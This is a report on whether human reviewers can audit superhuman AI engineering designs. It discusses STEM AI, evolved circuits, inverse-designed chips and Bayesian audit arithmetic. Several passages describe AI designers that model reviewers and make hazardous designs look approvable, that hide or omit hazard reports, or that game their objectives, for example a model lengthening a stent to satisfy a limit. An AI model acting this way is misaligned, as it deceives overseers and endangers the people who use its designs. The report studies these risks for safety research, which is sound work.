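# Auditing superhuman engineering designs for hazards their reviewers cannot see

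## What is left to human reviewers when the designer knows nothing about people?

In a design review, qualified people examine an engineering design before anyone builds, sells or relies on it. Reviewers compare drawings, calculations and test results with a specification, the list of things the design has to do, and they look for ways it could hurt someone. Looking for hazards is usually less work than it sounds, because the designer has already done much of it without being asked. For example, an engineer who has taken a shower knows that water can be too hot, so she will not design a heater that scalds, though she may never write that requirement down.

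Some AI safety researchers have proposed deliberately building very capable systems that lack knowledge about people. In this report, a human-blind design system is an AI that produces engineering designs without any model of human minds, bodies or values. Its designs could meet every requirement in a specification and still injure their users. If the system were much better at engineering than its reviewers, they might not understand why a design works, let alone what else it does.

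### The case for leaving people out

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls this idea STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems from these fields, then use transparency tools, which inspect a neural network's internal computations, to check that it reasons only about such problems. Without a detailed model of human behavior, it would be far less equipped to deceive its operators if it ever tried. It could still do plenty of valuable work. Hubinger mentions protein folding and nanotechnology, and thinks the economic gains from purely technical problems could exceed those from any other form of advanced AI.

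Kumar and Garrabrant make the longer argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human models" broadly, for anything in a system that represents what people want, approve of or do. Their main concern is auditing. A designer without human models is easier to audit independently because it has not learned what looks good to an auditor. They warn that modeling people accurately is very close to manipulating them, since a system that can predict an overseer's mistakes has the knowledge it needs to exploit them. They also worry about ordinary bugs. If a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong in an objective about abstract puzzle solving, the result is probably a useless machine, but the same mistake in an objective that encodes human preferences produces a machine that works against those preferences.

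Both texts describe weaknesses in this approach. Hubinger thinks a sandbox alone is not enough, because a model that considers only technical problems could still create other models that consider the outside world. Hubinger also expects that, at the limit of capability, the best STEM AIs will develop goals that put them at odds with people. The restriction also limits safety research. A system that is not allowed to think about humans cannot help align later systems with human wishes, so it could spread powerful technology without making AI any safer.

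These objections concern what the system itself might do, but Kumar and Garrabrant raise another that bears more directly on its products. They concede that explicit specifications are fragile and usually omit things people care about. A common remedy is to state the task loosely and let the machine work out what the user meant, but for that the machine needs a model of people. Their example is designing a mass transit system for a new city, a task that is hard even to state without modeling the riders. Somebody who wants to use a STEM AI on such a task must first restate it as a problem with no people in it, and the AI will not account for anything the restatement leaves out.

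### A heat exchanger for a water heater

An object as ordinary as the compact heat exchanger in a domestic water heater shows the same loss. In it, a hot fluid on one side of a metal wall warms tap water on the other. The manufacturer wants it to transfer a lot of heat, with little resistance to the flow and little metal. None of these goals seems to require an understanding of people.

Engineers already give this sort of problem to software. In *Topology optimization of two-fluid turbulent heat exchangers*, Kawabe, Ohtani and colleagues (2026) used a method that chooses what fills each point in a block of space, instead of adjusting the dimensions of a known shape. Each point has a number between 0 and 1. Low values represent the first fluid, high values the second, and a band in between the solid wall. The software varies these numbers to balance heat transfer against pressure loss, using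 a less computationally demanding approximation of the flow. The researchers then evaluated the candidates with a more accurate turbulence model, and the best designs beat a conventional pipe with a twisted tape inside by up to 22% on a combined measure of heat transfer and pressure loss.

An optimizer of this kind improves only what its objective measures. *Sparse Narrow-Band Topology Optimization for Large-Scale Thermal-Fluid Applications* (2025) describes a heat exchanger whose fluid is supposed to carry heat away from a hot sphere. With only pressure drop in the objective, the optimizer removed almost every obstruction, so the fluid ran straight past the sphere to the outlets and barely picked up any heat. When heat was given most of the weight, the pressure drop rose by about 33% and the temperature at a probe point fell by nearly 38%.

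For the water heater, the design system might minimize

J(x) = −a·Q(x) + b·Δp(x) + c·m(x)

where x is the shape, Q the heat transferred, Δp the pressure drop, m the mass, and a, b and c are positive weights that an engineer chooses. Every other property of the shape has a weight of zero. Two designs that tie on heat, pressure and mass are equally good to the optimizer, even if one of them poisons the household. It can be worse than indifference. If some harmful property tends to rise with Q, the search will push it up, because it is pushing up Q.

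A small change in how a water heater is used can create a scalding hazard. Suppose the exchanger passes 24 kilowatts into water that enters at 15 °C and flows at 10 liters a minute. The water leaves at about 49 °C, or 120 °F, the setting that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) recommends in *Avoiding Tap Water Scalds*. If someone turns the tap down by a quarter, the burner keeps its output and no control intervenes, the same heat goes into less water, which leaves at about 61 °C, a little over 140 °F. According to the CPSC, water at 120 °F can cause a third-degree burn after five minutes of exposure, while at 140 °F burns occur in six seconds. Yet the exchanger scores slightly better on J than before, because it transfers as much heat, weighs the same and loses less pressure at the lower flow. A mixing valve would solve the problem, but somebody has to know to ask for one. The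 equations of heat flow also don't show that the people most often hurt are the elderly and children under five.

The example has two further dangers. Metal can dissolve from the wall into drinking water, and the finely branched walls that improve heat transfer also expose the water to more metal. Bacteria can grow in warm, still water, and a dead-end pocket in the flow path may add almost no pressure drop. If the simulation covers only running water, it leaves out the hours when water stands overnight between showers.

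All of these are hazards. A hazard is a property or state of a design that can injure people, whether or not any part has failed. In the scalding case, every part works as designed. These are also unspecified hazards, meaning that no requirement, objective or test in the project mentions them. Hazard analysis covers how engineers might search for them systematically, though it has its own difficulties with unfamiliar designs.

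### Confirming and discovering

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether a design or model meets its stated specification, from validation, which is checking whether the specification or model fits the real use and the real world. A laboratory can verify the exchanger with a flow meter, thermometers, a pressure gauge and a scale. To validate it, somebody has to ask whether heat, pressure and mass were the right quantities to specify for a device that fills a child's bath.

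*AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent medical example in which OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra redesigned a magnesium stent, a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. The model had to lower the strain in the bends of the struts. The new stent had to open as wide inside as the original, shorten no more when expanded and use no more metal, limits that the paper calls "engineering choices rather than clinical criteria". Limited to fifteen simulations, the model cut the strain measure by 32%. To check the result, the researchers rebuilt and remeshed the best design. Its strain measure was then 0.1088 instead of 0.1085, and it still met every limit.

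The simulation that guided the redesign left out crimping, the step in which the stent is squeezed onto its balloon before it enters the body. To check the results, the researchers ran an earlier design by the same model through a fuller simulation that included crimping. The gains held up, with 63% less damage at the worst spot after full expansion. But this design needed about 16% more force to crimp, and the tips of facing bends touched when it was fully squeezed. The objective included neither effect. It is unclear whether a patient would ever notice, and the check only partly validates the design because it compared one simulation with another, not with a stent in an artery. Still, it revealed the side effects because someone knew that stents get crimped and a suitable model of crimping already existed, though a run took 17 to 39 hours instead of two.

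Reviewers therefore have two tasks that look similar on paper: confirming performance and discovering hazards. They finish the first when they have measured everything the specification lists. There is no such list for hazards, so they stop looking when they run out of time or ideas, and neither indicates how much they have missed. Good performance results are also weak evidence that a design is safe, because a harm nobody asked about can leave every requested measurement unchanged.

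Following the mechanism usually helps reviewers discover hazards. A reviewer traces the water through the exchanger, sees that it lingers in a warm pocket, and wonders what else happens to warm water that lingers. Reviewers lose this aid when a design is untraceable, meaning that qualified reviewers cannot follow its working principle from its parts to its behavior. They can still confirm the 24 kilowatts, but they cannot follow the steps at which someone who knows about skin or drinking water would have stopped to ask a question.

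Whether a system represents people is separate from whether reviewers can trace why its designs work. The optimizer of Kawabe and colleagues has no representation of a bather, but the researchers attribute its designs' performance to better mixing, more surface and smooth flow paths, which gives a reviewer an explanation to work with.

### How far today's systems are from the premise

Many current AI design tools are nearly the opposite of a STEM AI, because they run on language models trained on human text. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026) describes such models translating design requirements into computational specifications, coordinating the numerical tools and using the results to guide the search. The agent in *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (2025) designs a heat sink, a device similar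 to the exchanger, from an open-ended request in plain English. The training text of a system like this very probably included the advice to turn down the water heater, and the system might mention it.

That background does affect the designs. In a side test, Starostina and colleagues gave Astra the stent's numbers without telling it what the part was. Astra moved a link away from one of the points that hold the stent still in the simulation. This avoided an artifact of the setup but did not improve the stent, which shortened 66% more on expansion. When the physics was restored, Astra proposed sensible changes to the struts. The evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of single calls, but it suggests that context from human text steers a design toward the real object and away from quirks of the simulation.

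Knowledge about people does not fully solve the problem, though. Two of the three answers that identified the part as a stent also made it longer. This lowers the percentage shortening without any real improvement, which is why the researchers set that limit as an absolute length. The extra crimping force also came from a model with all of its human text intact. Kumar and Garrabrant advise developers to model humans very well or not at all. Today's tools fall between the two, with a good deal of incidental knowledge about people and no guarantee that any of it will affect the design.

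The existing systems closest to this premise come from Polymathic AI, a research collaboration that trains large models on scientific data. Its project lead, Shirley Ho, complains in the Simons Foundation's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (2026) that chatbots are "not grounded in physical reality". The foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* (2025) describes two of the group's models. Walrus learned fluid behavior from 15 terabytes of data on 19 scenarios, including merging neutron stars and acoustic waves. AION-1 learned from more than 200 million observations of stars, quasars and galaxies. Both models simulate, predict and fill in missing information rather than design anything. Still, an engineer who used a model like Walrus to score a topology optimizer's candidates would have a modest design system that knows nothing about people, and the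 combination doesn't seem unusual.

A designer that combines this ignorance of people with engineering skill far beyond its reviewers' is still hypothetical. Reviewers would confirm the performance of its designs roughly as they do now, through patient measurement. But people alone would have to find the hazards, looking for harms that no document names in objects they cannot explain. They could use certification rules, hazard analysis, simulation, toxicity prediction and staged release, and perhaps restrict the designer or use other machines as reviewers. It is unclear whether they would find a harm before it reached someone.

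## Do designs that experts cannot explain already exist?

Such designs exist in a few fields, though fewer than the headlines suggest. Engineers have built antennas and chips in shapes that no person would have drawn, and some of these engineers say they cannot explain why their chips work. Designs can be hard to understand in different ways, some much worse for a reviewer than others.

For some designs, such as the heat exchangers of Kawabe and colleagues, only the search is opaque. Nobody can retrace how the software arrived at the shape, but engineers can analyze the finished object like any other. Other designs lack an intelligible principle. A simulator predicts their behavior accurately, but nobody can say what each part is for. The worst case for a reviewer is missing physics, where a design depends on an effect that the engineers' model leaves out, so even a flawless run of the simulation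 gives the wrong answer. Missing physics or the lack of an intelligible principle makes a design untraceable, but an opaque search alone does not.

### A strange shape with ordinary physics

In March 2006 NASA launched Space Technology 5 (ST5), three satellites of about 25 kilograms each, with a radio antenna that software had designed. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, who developed it, used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of candidates, keeps the better ones and repeats. Each candidate was a short list of instructions for shaping a wire, such as going forward a certain distance or turning by a certain angle. A simulator predicted how the wire would radiate, and the software computed a score

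F = v · g · s

where v penalizes power that reflects back toward the transmitter, g a weak signal in the required directions, and s a signal that varies around the spinning satellite. Lower scores were better.

The winning antenna was a crooked, organic-looking wire that its designers thought an expert would be unlikely to come up with. It met the mission's requirements when they tested it in an echo-free chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. On a mock-up of the spacecraft, two evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for two conventional helical antennas from a contractor.

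Linden and colleagues don't give a purpose for each bend, but they could still reason about the antenna's shape. Their first evolved antenna had four identical arms and met the original requirements. During its flight qualification, NASA changed the mission's launch vehicle, which put the satellites into a much lower orbit, and the antenna now had to work straight up as well. The engineers knew that four symmetrical arms leave a dead spot in that direction, so they limited the new search to a single arm and had a replacement in less than a month. Since they could infer a weakness from the antenna's symmetry, the design was not very mysterious, although the search that produced it was opaque.

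### Chips designed backward

The stronger claims are about radio-frequency chips, which send and receive signals in phones, satellites and car radars. An engineer usually starts with a known component, such as a spiral of metal, and adjusts its dimensions. In inverse design, the engineer specifies only the behavior, and software finds the shape. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to millimeter-wave chips, the high-frequency kind in 5G modems.

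To design a patterned piece of metal that guides signals, engineers first set a target for how much of a signal entering at one connection should come out at each of the others, over a range of frequencies. They then divide the available area into pixels, each either metal or empty. Even a 16 by 16 grid allows 2²⁵⁶ layouts, or about 10⁷⁷, and an accurate electromagnetic simulation of a single layout takes time. So they train a neural network, called a surrogate model, on simulated layouts until it can estimate the result almost at once. One network in *Generative Deep-Learning Design of Single- and Dual-Polarized Four-Port MIMO Antennas* (2026) estimates the behavior of antenna layouts between 5 and 8 gigahertz.

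The software now looks for the layout x that minimizes

E(x) = Σ |Ŝ(x, f) − S*(f)|²

where S* is the target, Ŝ the surrogate's estimate and the sum runs over the frequencies f. The antenna paper uses a genetic algorithm for this step, a relative of the method behind the ST5 antenna. The best layouts then go through the full simulation. This check is necessary because a search over so many estimates tends to pick out the ones that are wrong in a flattering direction. If a layout survives, a factory makes the chip, and the engineers measure it and compare the result with the target.

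Karahan and colleagues report that their method produces chip designs in minutes. In Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*, Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work at Princeton, says the structures look randomly shaped and that humans cannot really understand them. His team had the chips made and found that they performed better than existing designs. He also says that many of the algorithm's designs did not work and that human designers still have to correct its mistakes.

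Live Science does not say whether those designs failed in the full simulation or as finished chips. If the full simulation exposed the failures, the surrogate was wrong, but the mistake was found before the chips were made. Failures in finished chips would be worse for anyone who relies on simulation, because the simulator itself would have missed something.

A group at the University of Southern California designs chips without a neural network. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes how the doctoral student Vinay Chenna starts with a simple shape and flips pixels at random. After each flip, the software runs a full simulation and keeps the change only if the circuit improved. The designs use up to seven layers of metal, and a single component can have 10³²⁴ possible layouts. A commercial foundry, Tower Semiconductor,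 made the chips with its standard process. Power amplifiers designed this way reached more than 30% efficiency at the frequencies that car radars use.

Chenna says there is no explanation yet for why these geometries work. His professor, Hossein Hashemi, has designed such chips by hand for nearly 30 years and says he can't explain it either. So trial and error without a neural network also produces shapes that its inventors do not understand, even though every step is easy to follow.

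Software is also designing more of the chip. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025), from Princeton, describes a system that uses reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to choose the circuit and its component values. It then generates the metal structures that connect the circuit. The system turns a specification into a layout ready for the factory, and the researchers again made and measured chips. They call the designs "often non-traditional and non-intuitive".

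The evidence that people cannot understand these designs is weaker than the headline suggests. Hashemi qualifies his answer with "at this time", and neither article describes anyone spending months analyzing one of these structures. The researchers report that they have no explanation, which does not show that none exists. According to Live Science, conventional chips of this type are also often so complex that no one fully understands what happens inside them, so engineers stay close to what worked before. The physics is familiar, and a simulator can compute the current at any point in the metal, but a map of currents does not explain why the metal has its shape. Engineers can give that explanation for a spiral, but for now they cannot give it for these chips.

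### What months of work recovered

Physicists had the same problem with gravitational-wave detectors, and they seriously tried to explain the designs. LIGO, a detector in the United States, sends laser light along arms four kilometers long and measures changes in their length smaller than a proton. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used an algorithm called Urania to arrange a detector's lasers, mirrors and beam splitters. Urania starts with a large grid of these parts. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so the algorithm can search through different layouts by adjusting numbers such as a mirror's transparency.

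After about 1.5 million processor-hours, Urania had found at least 50 layouts that beat Voyager, a planned next-generation detector, in simulation, even after the researchers had tuned Voyager for each task. The best layouts were 2.2 to 5.3 times as sensitive in these simulations, depending on the signals they targeted.

Rana Adhikari, one of the three, recalls in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the early outputs were "really not comprehensible by people". Making sense of them took months of effort. Krenn and colleagues first removed every part that hardly affected the sensitivity. They also switched off individual effects in the simulator. For example, they gave all the mirrors infinite mass, so that light could not move them, and compared the results. In a detector meant for exploding stars, they found that the push of the light amplified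 the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. The researchers recognized this as a new version of the already familiar optical spring.

Another layout sent the light through an additional three-kilometer ring before it reached the detector. According to Quanta Magazine, the team concluded that the ring probably reduced quantum noise by a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

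Krenn's software also designed a smaller experiment, for entangling two photons that had never interacted. The design looked so unlike the standard arrangement that Krenn was convinced it was wrong. His group confirmed the design with a separate mathematical analysis, and in December 2024 a team at Nanjing University reported building it successfully.

Making a design easier to explain can also make it perform worse. In the detector work, the researchers gave up half the sensitivity of a design for detecting signals from merging neutron stars to make it simple enough to describe. They work through only three layouts in detail, and the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* says that many of the tricks Urania found are still "completely alien" to them. So people can understand at least some of these designs, but we don't yet know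 whether they can understand the rest.

Krenn and colleagues also found a problem in their simplified designs. The main search had left out the noise from heat in the mirror coatings, which they calculated to be "unacceptably high" wherever light bounced between mirrors that were very close together. They ran the optimization again with a minimum distance of 5 meters instead of 10 centimeters. If the software checked too few frequencies, Urania also exploited the test by placing extremely narrow peaks of sensitivity exactly on those frequencies. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* lists further effects missing from the noise model, such as thermal motion in the mirror suspensions and noise from the controls that keep the mirrors aligned. In each case physicists could name the missing effect because they have decades of experience with real detectors.

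### A circuit with cells connected to nothing

Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex went further and used no simulator. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes his attempt to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose connections software can rewrite, and let evolution use 100 of its cells. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts a full millisecond or a tenth of one. The circuit had no clock, so it had no obvious way to measure the length of a cycle, and many people thought the task was impossible.

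Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each a complete wiring plan. His computer loaded each plan onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and scored the plan by how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

Thompson froze cells at constant values and watched for loss of performance to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 of the 100 had to stay active. Some of these had no wired path to the output, and freezing one of them severely degraded the circuit even though its own output was not connected to anything. He suspected that these cells acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling between neighboring cells, effects that a digital wiring diagram does not show.

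The circuit was also fragile. It worked perfectly over the 10 °C range that the chip had experienced during evolution, but the output began to flicker when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C. The best design lost about 7% of its score when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later explained much of the circuit's behavior in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*. The circuit responds to each pulse's length within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, yet every part they could observe was inactive during the pulse. They could trace how most of the circuit turns a tiny initial difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie next to the wires where timing is most sensitive, and changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as disturbing those cells.

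But despite a thorough investigation, they never found where the circuit keeps its record of the pulse's length, which is central to how it works. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect. Their best guess was a small stray electrical charge that builds up or drains away during the pulse. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Layzell and his colleague Jon Bird had similar difficulty a few years later in analyzing many evolved oscillators, circuits that produce a repeating signal.

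An engineer would probably worry most that a circuit like this might run well for a long time and then suddenly change its behavior, which no short test would reveal. Although Thompson and Layzell did not know how the timing works, they showed that each pulse returns the logic to the same fixed state, which makes a slow drift into failure very unlikely. A partial explanation can therefore be enough to rule out a particular hazard, provided someone has thought of that hazard.

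Krenn's team had left out an effect that would have spoiled their detector designs, whereas Thompson's circuit needs an effect that nobody has identified. Software that searches inside a simulator can produce a design that fails in reality, but it gets no reward for using an effect the simulator lacks. It is rewarded for using such effects once it tests its candidates on real hardware, as Thompson's did. A future design system with its own laboratory would be rewarded for them too, and would have many more to draw on.

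### Which of these could hurt someone

None of these designs could have hurt many people. The ST5 satellites carried no crew, the detectors so far exist only in simulation, and Thompson's circuit was a laboratory experiment. The stent that Starostina and colleagues redesigned could injure a patient, but engineers can see what changed in its struts and how it behaves under strain. It was also a research design and was not on sale.

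The radio-frequency chips come closest to being used where a failure could kill someone. Gruet mentions car radar among their uses, and Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* describes a grant of nearly $10 million to automate the design of such chips, with self-driving cars and health care among the intended applications. Several large chip companies advise the project. Neither source describes such a chip in a car that people drive. If one is installed in a car's radar, a pedestrian's safety could depend on a design with no intelligible principle.

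Of the circuits discussed here, only Thompson's is known to rely on missing physics, and it never became a product. That is weak reassurance about products already in use, because the circuit performed perfectly on the test it was evolved to pass. Thompson discovered that it depended on unconnected cells only because he froze them and watched an oscilloscope for minutes at a time. A manufacturer whose chip meets its specification has little reason to do the same.

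## Is a designer that ignores people easier to audit?

Leaving people out of a design system may make its designs easier to judge, though it also makes its hazards harder to foresee. Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue this using the example of a mass transit system for a new city. Suppose developers have built a very capable AI and are fairly confident that it is safe for the job. They run it in a sandbox on data for an invented city, then on stranger ones to see how it handles unfamiliar input. The plans look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments in their favor. The developers must now decide whether to give the AI the real city's data and build what it proposes.

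Kumar and Garrabrant think the decision depends heavily on whether the AI models people. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from how people judge whether they are getting it, such as by approving a plan after a limited time with it. A review board can only make judgments of this kind, even though riders need a system they would want on reflection. An AI that can predict the board's approval can win it by designing a better system, but making a bad one look good may be easier.

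For example, a board that reads route maps and average travel times may never notice that the last bus leaves ten minutes before the last train arrives. An AI with a good model of the board could find out that it can save money by cutting late connections without the board noticing. An AI that knows only about vehicles, roads and timetables could also schedule the last bus too early, but nothing would steer its mistakes toward what the board doesn't check, so a plan that looks good is better evidence that the plan is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with an exam, which measures knowledge fairly well if students have studied the material and less well if they have studied past exams.

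They want an independent audit, a check whose errors are not correlated with whatever shaped the design. They express the idea through mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

The sum runs over every pair of values that X and Y can take. The result is in bits, and it is zero when X and Y are independent. Kumar and Garrabrant claim that modeling people raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgment used to audit them, but they don't calculate it for any real system.

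Mutual information, taken literally, is too broad a measure of whether a system models people, because a designer that knows only physics shares a lot of information with any reviewer who has studied physics. In the discussion transcribed in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), Donald Hobson suggests counting only the information left over once physics and other background facts are known. Garrabrant says he never meant plain mutual information to be the test, and that the right concept may not exist yet.

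An audit can also miss errors when the reviewer uses the same physics simulation as the designer. The search that designed the gravitational-wave detectors left out noise from heat in the mirror coatings, and a reviewer who reran the same simulation would have left it out too. Removing the designer's models of people does not prevent such errors.

### What an approval is worth

Some invented numbers show how much the argument can deliver. Suppose 10% of a system's designs are hazardous and reviewers pass 95% of the safe ones. If h is the share of hazardous designs that they also pass, then by Bayes' rule

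P(hazardous | approved) = 0.10·h / (0.10·h + 0.90·0.95)

Out of 1,000 designs, 900 are safe, and the reviewers pass 855 of them. If they pass only 20 of the 100 hazardous designs, they approve 875 in all, and 2.3% of the approved designs are hazardous. The table compares this with two worse cases. Its last column gives the mutual information between the reviewers' verdict and whether the design is hazardous, which would be 0.47 bits for a perfect verdict.

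| Case | Hazardous designs passed | Chance that an approved design is hazardous | Information in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recognize most hazards | 20% | 2.3% | 0.21 bits |
| The designer has learned to please them | 90% | 9.5% | 0.003 bits |
| Reviewers cannot see the hazard | 95% | 10% | 0 bits |

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument is about the difference between the first two rows. If the designer learns to please its reviewers, approved designs are about four times as likely to be hazardous, and a human-blind system avoids that. But in the last row, reviewers approve hazardous and safe designs at the same rate, so their approval is not evidence of safety. Since no one has fooled them, a designer that knew even less about people would not improve their verdict. Independence preserves reviewers' existing ability to detect hazards but does not help them with hazards they cannot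 see.

Real designs would have both visible and invisible hazards. If half the hazards are invisible and reviewers catch the rest at the rate in the first row, 6.3% of a human-blind system's approved designs are hazardous, against 9.8% for the system that pleases its reviewers. If nine in ten are invisible, the figures are 9.3% and just under 10%. Independence therefore helps most with designs that reviewers understand well and least with untraceable ones, where they probably miss more hazards.

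These comparisons also assume that both systems produce hazardous designs equally often, which favors the human-blind system because nothing steers it away from scalding water or a step that a wheelchair cannot climb. When reviewers can see the hazards, it could produce hazardous designs a third of the time, instead of a tenth, before its approved designs became as dangerous as those of the system that pleases reviewers. When reviewers cannot see the hazards, there is no such margin, and if a third of its designs were hazardous, a third of its approved designs would be too.

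### Designs that survive rejection

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a system without human models can still fool its reviewers. If the sandboxed AI produces a flawed transit plan and the reviewers notice, the developers will reject the plan and debug the AI. They will probably repeat this until the reviewers stop objecting. The objections can stop because the flaw is gone or because it has moved somewhere the reviewers don't look, and the developers can't easily tell which. Over many rounds, they select for systems whose output passes the audit, even though no part of any system represents an auditor.

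Of the same 1,000 designs, 100 are hazardous, and in the best case the reviewers catch 80 of them. Suppose the developers revise every rejected design until it passes, and the revisions remove three quarters of the detected hazards but only hide the rest. These 20 hidden hazards add to the 20 that the reviewers missed at first, so 40 of the 1,000 approved designs, or 4%, are hazardous. If the revisions hide half of the detected hazards, the figure is 6%. If they hide all of them, the figure is 10%, the same as without any review.

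This doesn't happen if the developers discard each rejected design and start again without learning from the rejection. The first design to pass is then hazardous with the original probability of 2.3%. That would be wasteful, though, and few engineers would ignore a useful objection. A second team that took no part in the earlier rounds could catch some of the hidden hazards, provided it doesn't look in the same places as the first.

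Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that models people, because it acts less often. Thompson's computer scored about 250,000 wiring plans in the search that produced his evolved circuit. In a search of that size, a design system with a model of its reviewers could consult that model for every candidate, whereas a real review board might reject a few dozen designs in a year. The comparison is reasonable, but a few dozen rejections can still do harm if each one comes with a detailed explanation of what the reviewers noticed.

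### A designer that cannot warn anyone

A designer that knows nothing about people also can't warn reviewers about hazards to them. An engineer who hands over a water heater can add that it needs a mixing valve, or that a family with small children should turn it down. A human-blind system can report the outlet temperature at every flow rate, but it has no basis for flagging 61 °C as dangerous, so reviewers have to pick that result out from all the others themselves. Users get no warning either, unless a reviewer thinks to add one.

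This loss matters most for hazards that reviewers can't see. Suppose all 100 hazardous designs have hazards of this kind, but the designer understands people and honestly reports 60 of them. The reviewers reject those 60 and pass 38 of the remaining 40. Then 4.3% of the approved designs are hazardous, compared with 10% for a human-blind system whose reviewers had no help from the designer.

A system that knows enough about people to report a hazard may not report it honestly, because it also knows enough to leave it out. If its developers reward it for getting designs approved, they penalize every report that leads to a rejection, and Kumar and Garrabrant's worry then applies in full. Which kind of designer is safer to review depends on how many hazards reviewers could find without help and how far they can trust the designer's reports.

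### How people get back in

The discussion so far has covered designers that either model people or don't. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind and the argument's most persistent critic, doubts that the division is so clear for a useful system. In his comments on the post, he measures the information needed to specify a system's behavior in bits. Each bit halves the range of things the system might do, so twenty bits pick out one behavior in about a million. He argues that a useful system needs many bits about what people want, and that withholding them makes it less useful. In his view, a system that has them understands people well, whether or not anyone intended it to.

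Shah returned to the audit argument in early 2021. He accepted that less independent audits increase the risk, all else equal, but thought this mattered far less than building the system correctly in the first place. He also argued that an audit can succeed only if the design suits people's preferences, and that a system producing such a design must already contain some information about those preferences.

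The last point counts against a strict reading of mutual information but weakens the practical argument less. The weights in the water heater's objective show that somebody wants hot water and doesn't want to pay for much metal, but not which pages of a report a tired reviewer skips. A designer needs information about how reviewers behave to exploit their mistakes, and it can have plenty of information about what people want without that.

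Still, the second kind can arise by accident. *Thoughts on Human Models* warns that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever made them, and suggests that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Engineering data is somewhere in between. A library of past designs contains no psychology, but if every design in it passed a review, it records what reviewers accept. A system trained on that library could learn to imitate the look of an approvable design without any concept of a reviewer, and its developers might sincerely call it human-blind.

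In the February 2021 discussion that Bensinger transcribes, Shah treats human modeling as a matter of degree. He thinks the amount a system does depends mainly on its task. Physics requires little, while sales and marketing require a lot. Garrabrant replies that the training method matters too. If people judge only a system's results, those results may contain little information about people. If they also judge how it reasons, their feedback contains a lot of information about human thinking, which the system will pick up. Shah says he had not appreciated this. He guesses that such feedback might multiply the information about humans in a physics system by ten and add about 1% in a marketing system, though he admits he made up the ten.

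Feedback on reasoning is one of the few ways to push a system toward methods that people can follow. Both men in this exchange acknowledge that without it, the system may solve its problems in an alien way that is hard to understand. Developers who withhold that feedback keep the audit more independent, but they also make untraceable designs more likely, and reviewers probably miss more hazards in those designs. In the calculation's table, these developers avoid the second row but risk ending up in the third.

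Garrabrant now emphasizes watching the system itself, and no longer considers the audit of finished designs the strongest reason to avoid human models. He expects it to be easier to tell thinking about physics from thinking about people than to tell harmless thinking about people from manipulation, so overseers could forbid all thinking about people. That would address deception by the designer, but an overseer who confirmed that the system had thought only about heat and metal would still not know whether the water scalds.

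Shah agrees that a system restricted to science and engineering is probably the lower risk while it is only somewhat smarter than people. Like Hubinger, he fears it much more at far higher levels of ability, where a desire for more resources might lead it to learn about people after all. He still would not fund research on the approach, although he favors steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from marketing. Garrabrant doesn't claim that the approach is likely to work either. He wants researchers to explore it because its risks differ in kind from those of systems that learn from people, and he is not satisfied with any of the alternatives.

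## Why do reviewers miss fatal flaws in designs they could understand?

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument for human-blind designers depends on reviewers catching most of the hazards they can see. The best case in the calculation above used a catch rate of 80%, a number picked for the arithmetic. Ordinary engineering gives some reason to doubt that reviewers catch that many. In the two collapses described here, several qualified people approved the design, yet investigators later explained the failure with methods that structural engineers use every day.

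### One rod or two

On July 17, 1981, two of the walkways hanging above the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell while a crowd was gathered there for a dance. Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues (1982) count 113 dead and 186 injured in their National Bureau of Standards report, *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse*. Later records, including the Missouri Court of Appeals' opinion in *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988), give 114 dead.

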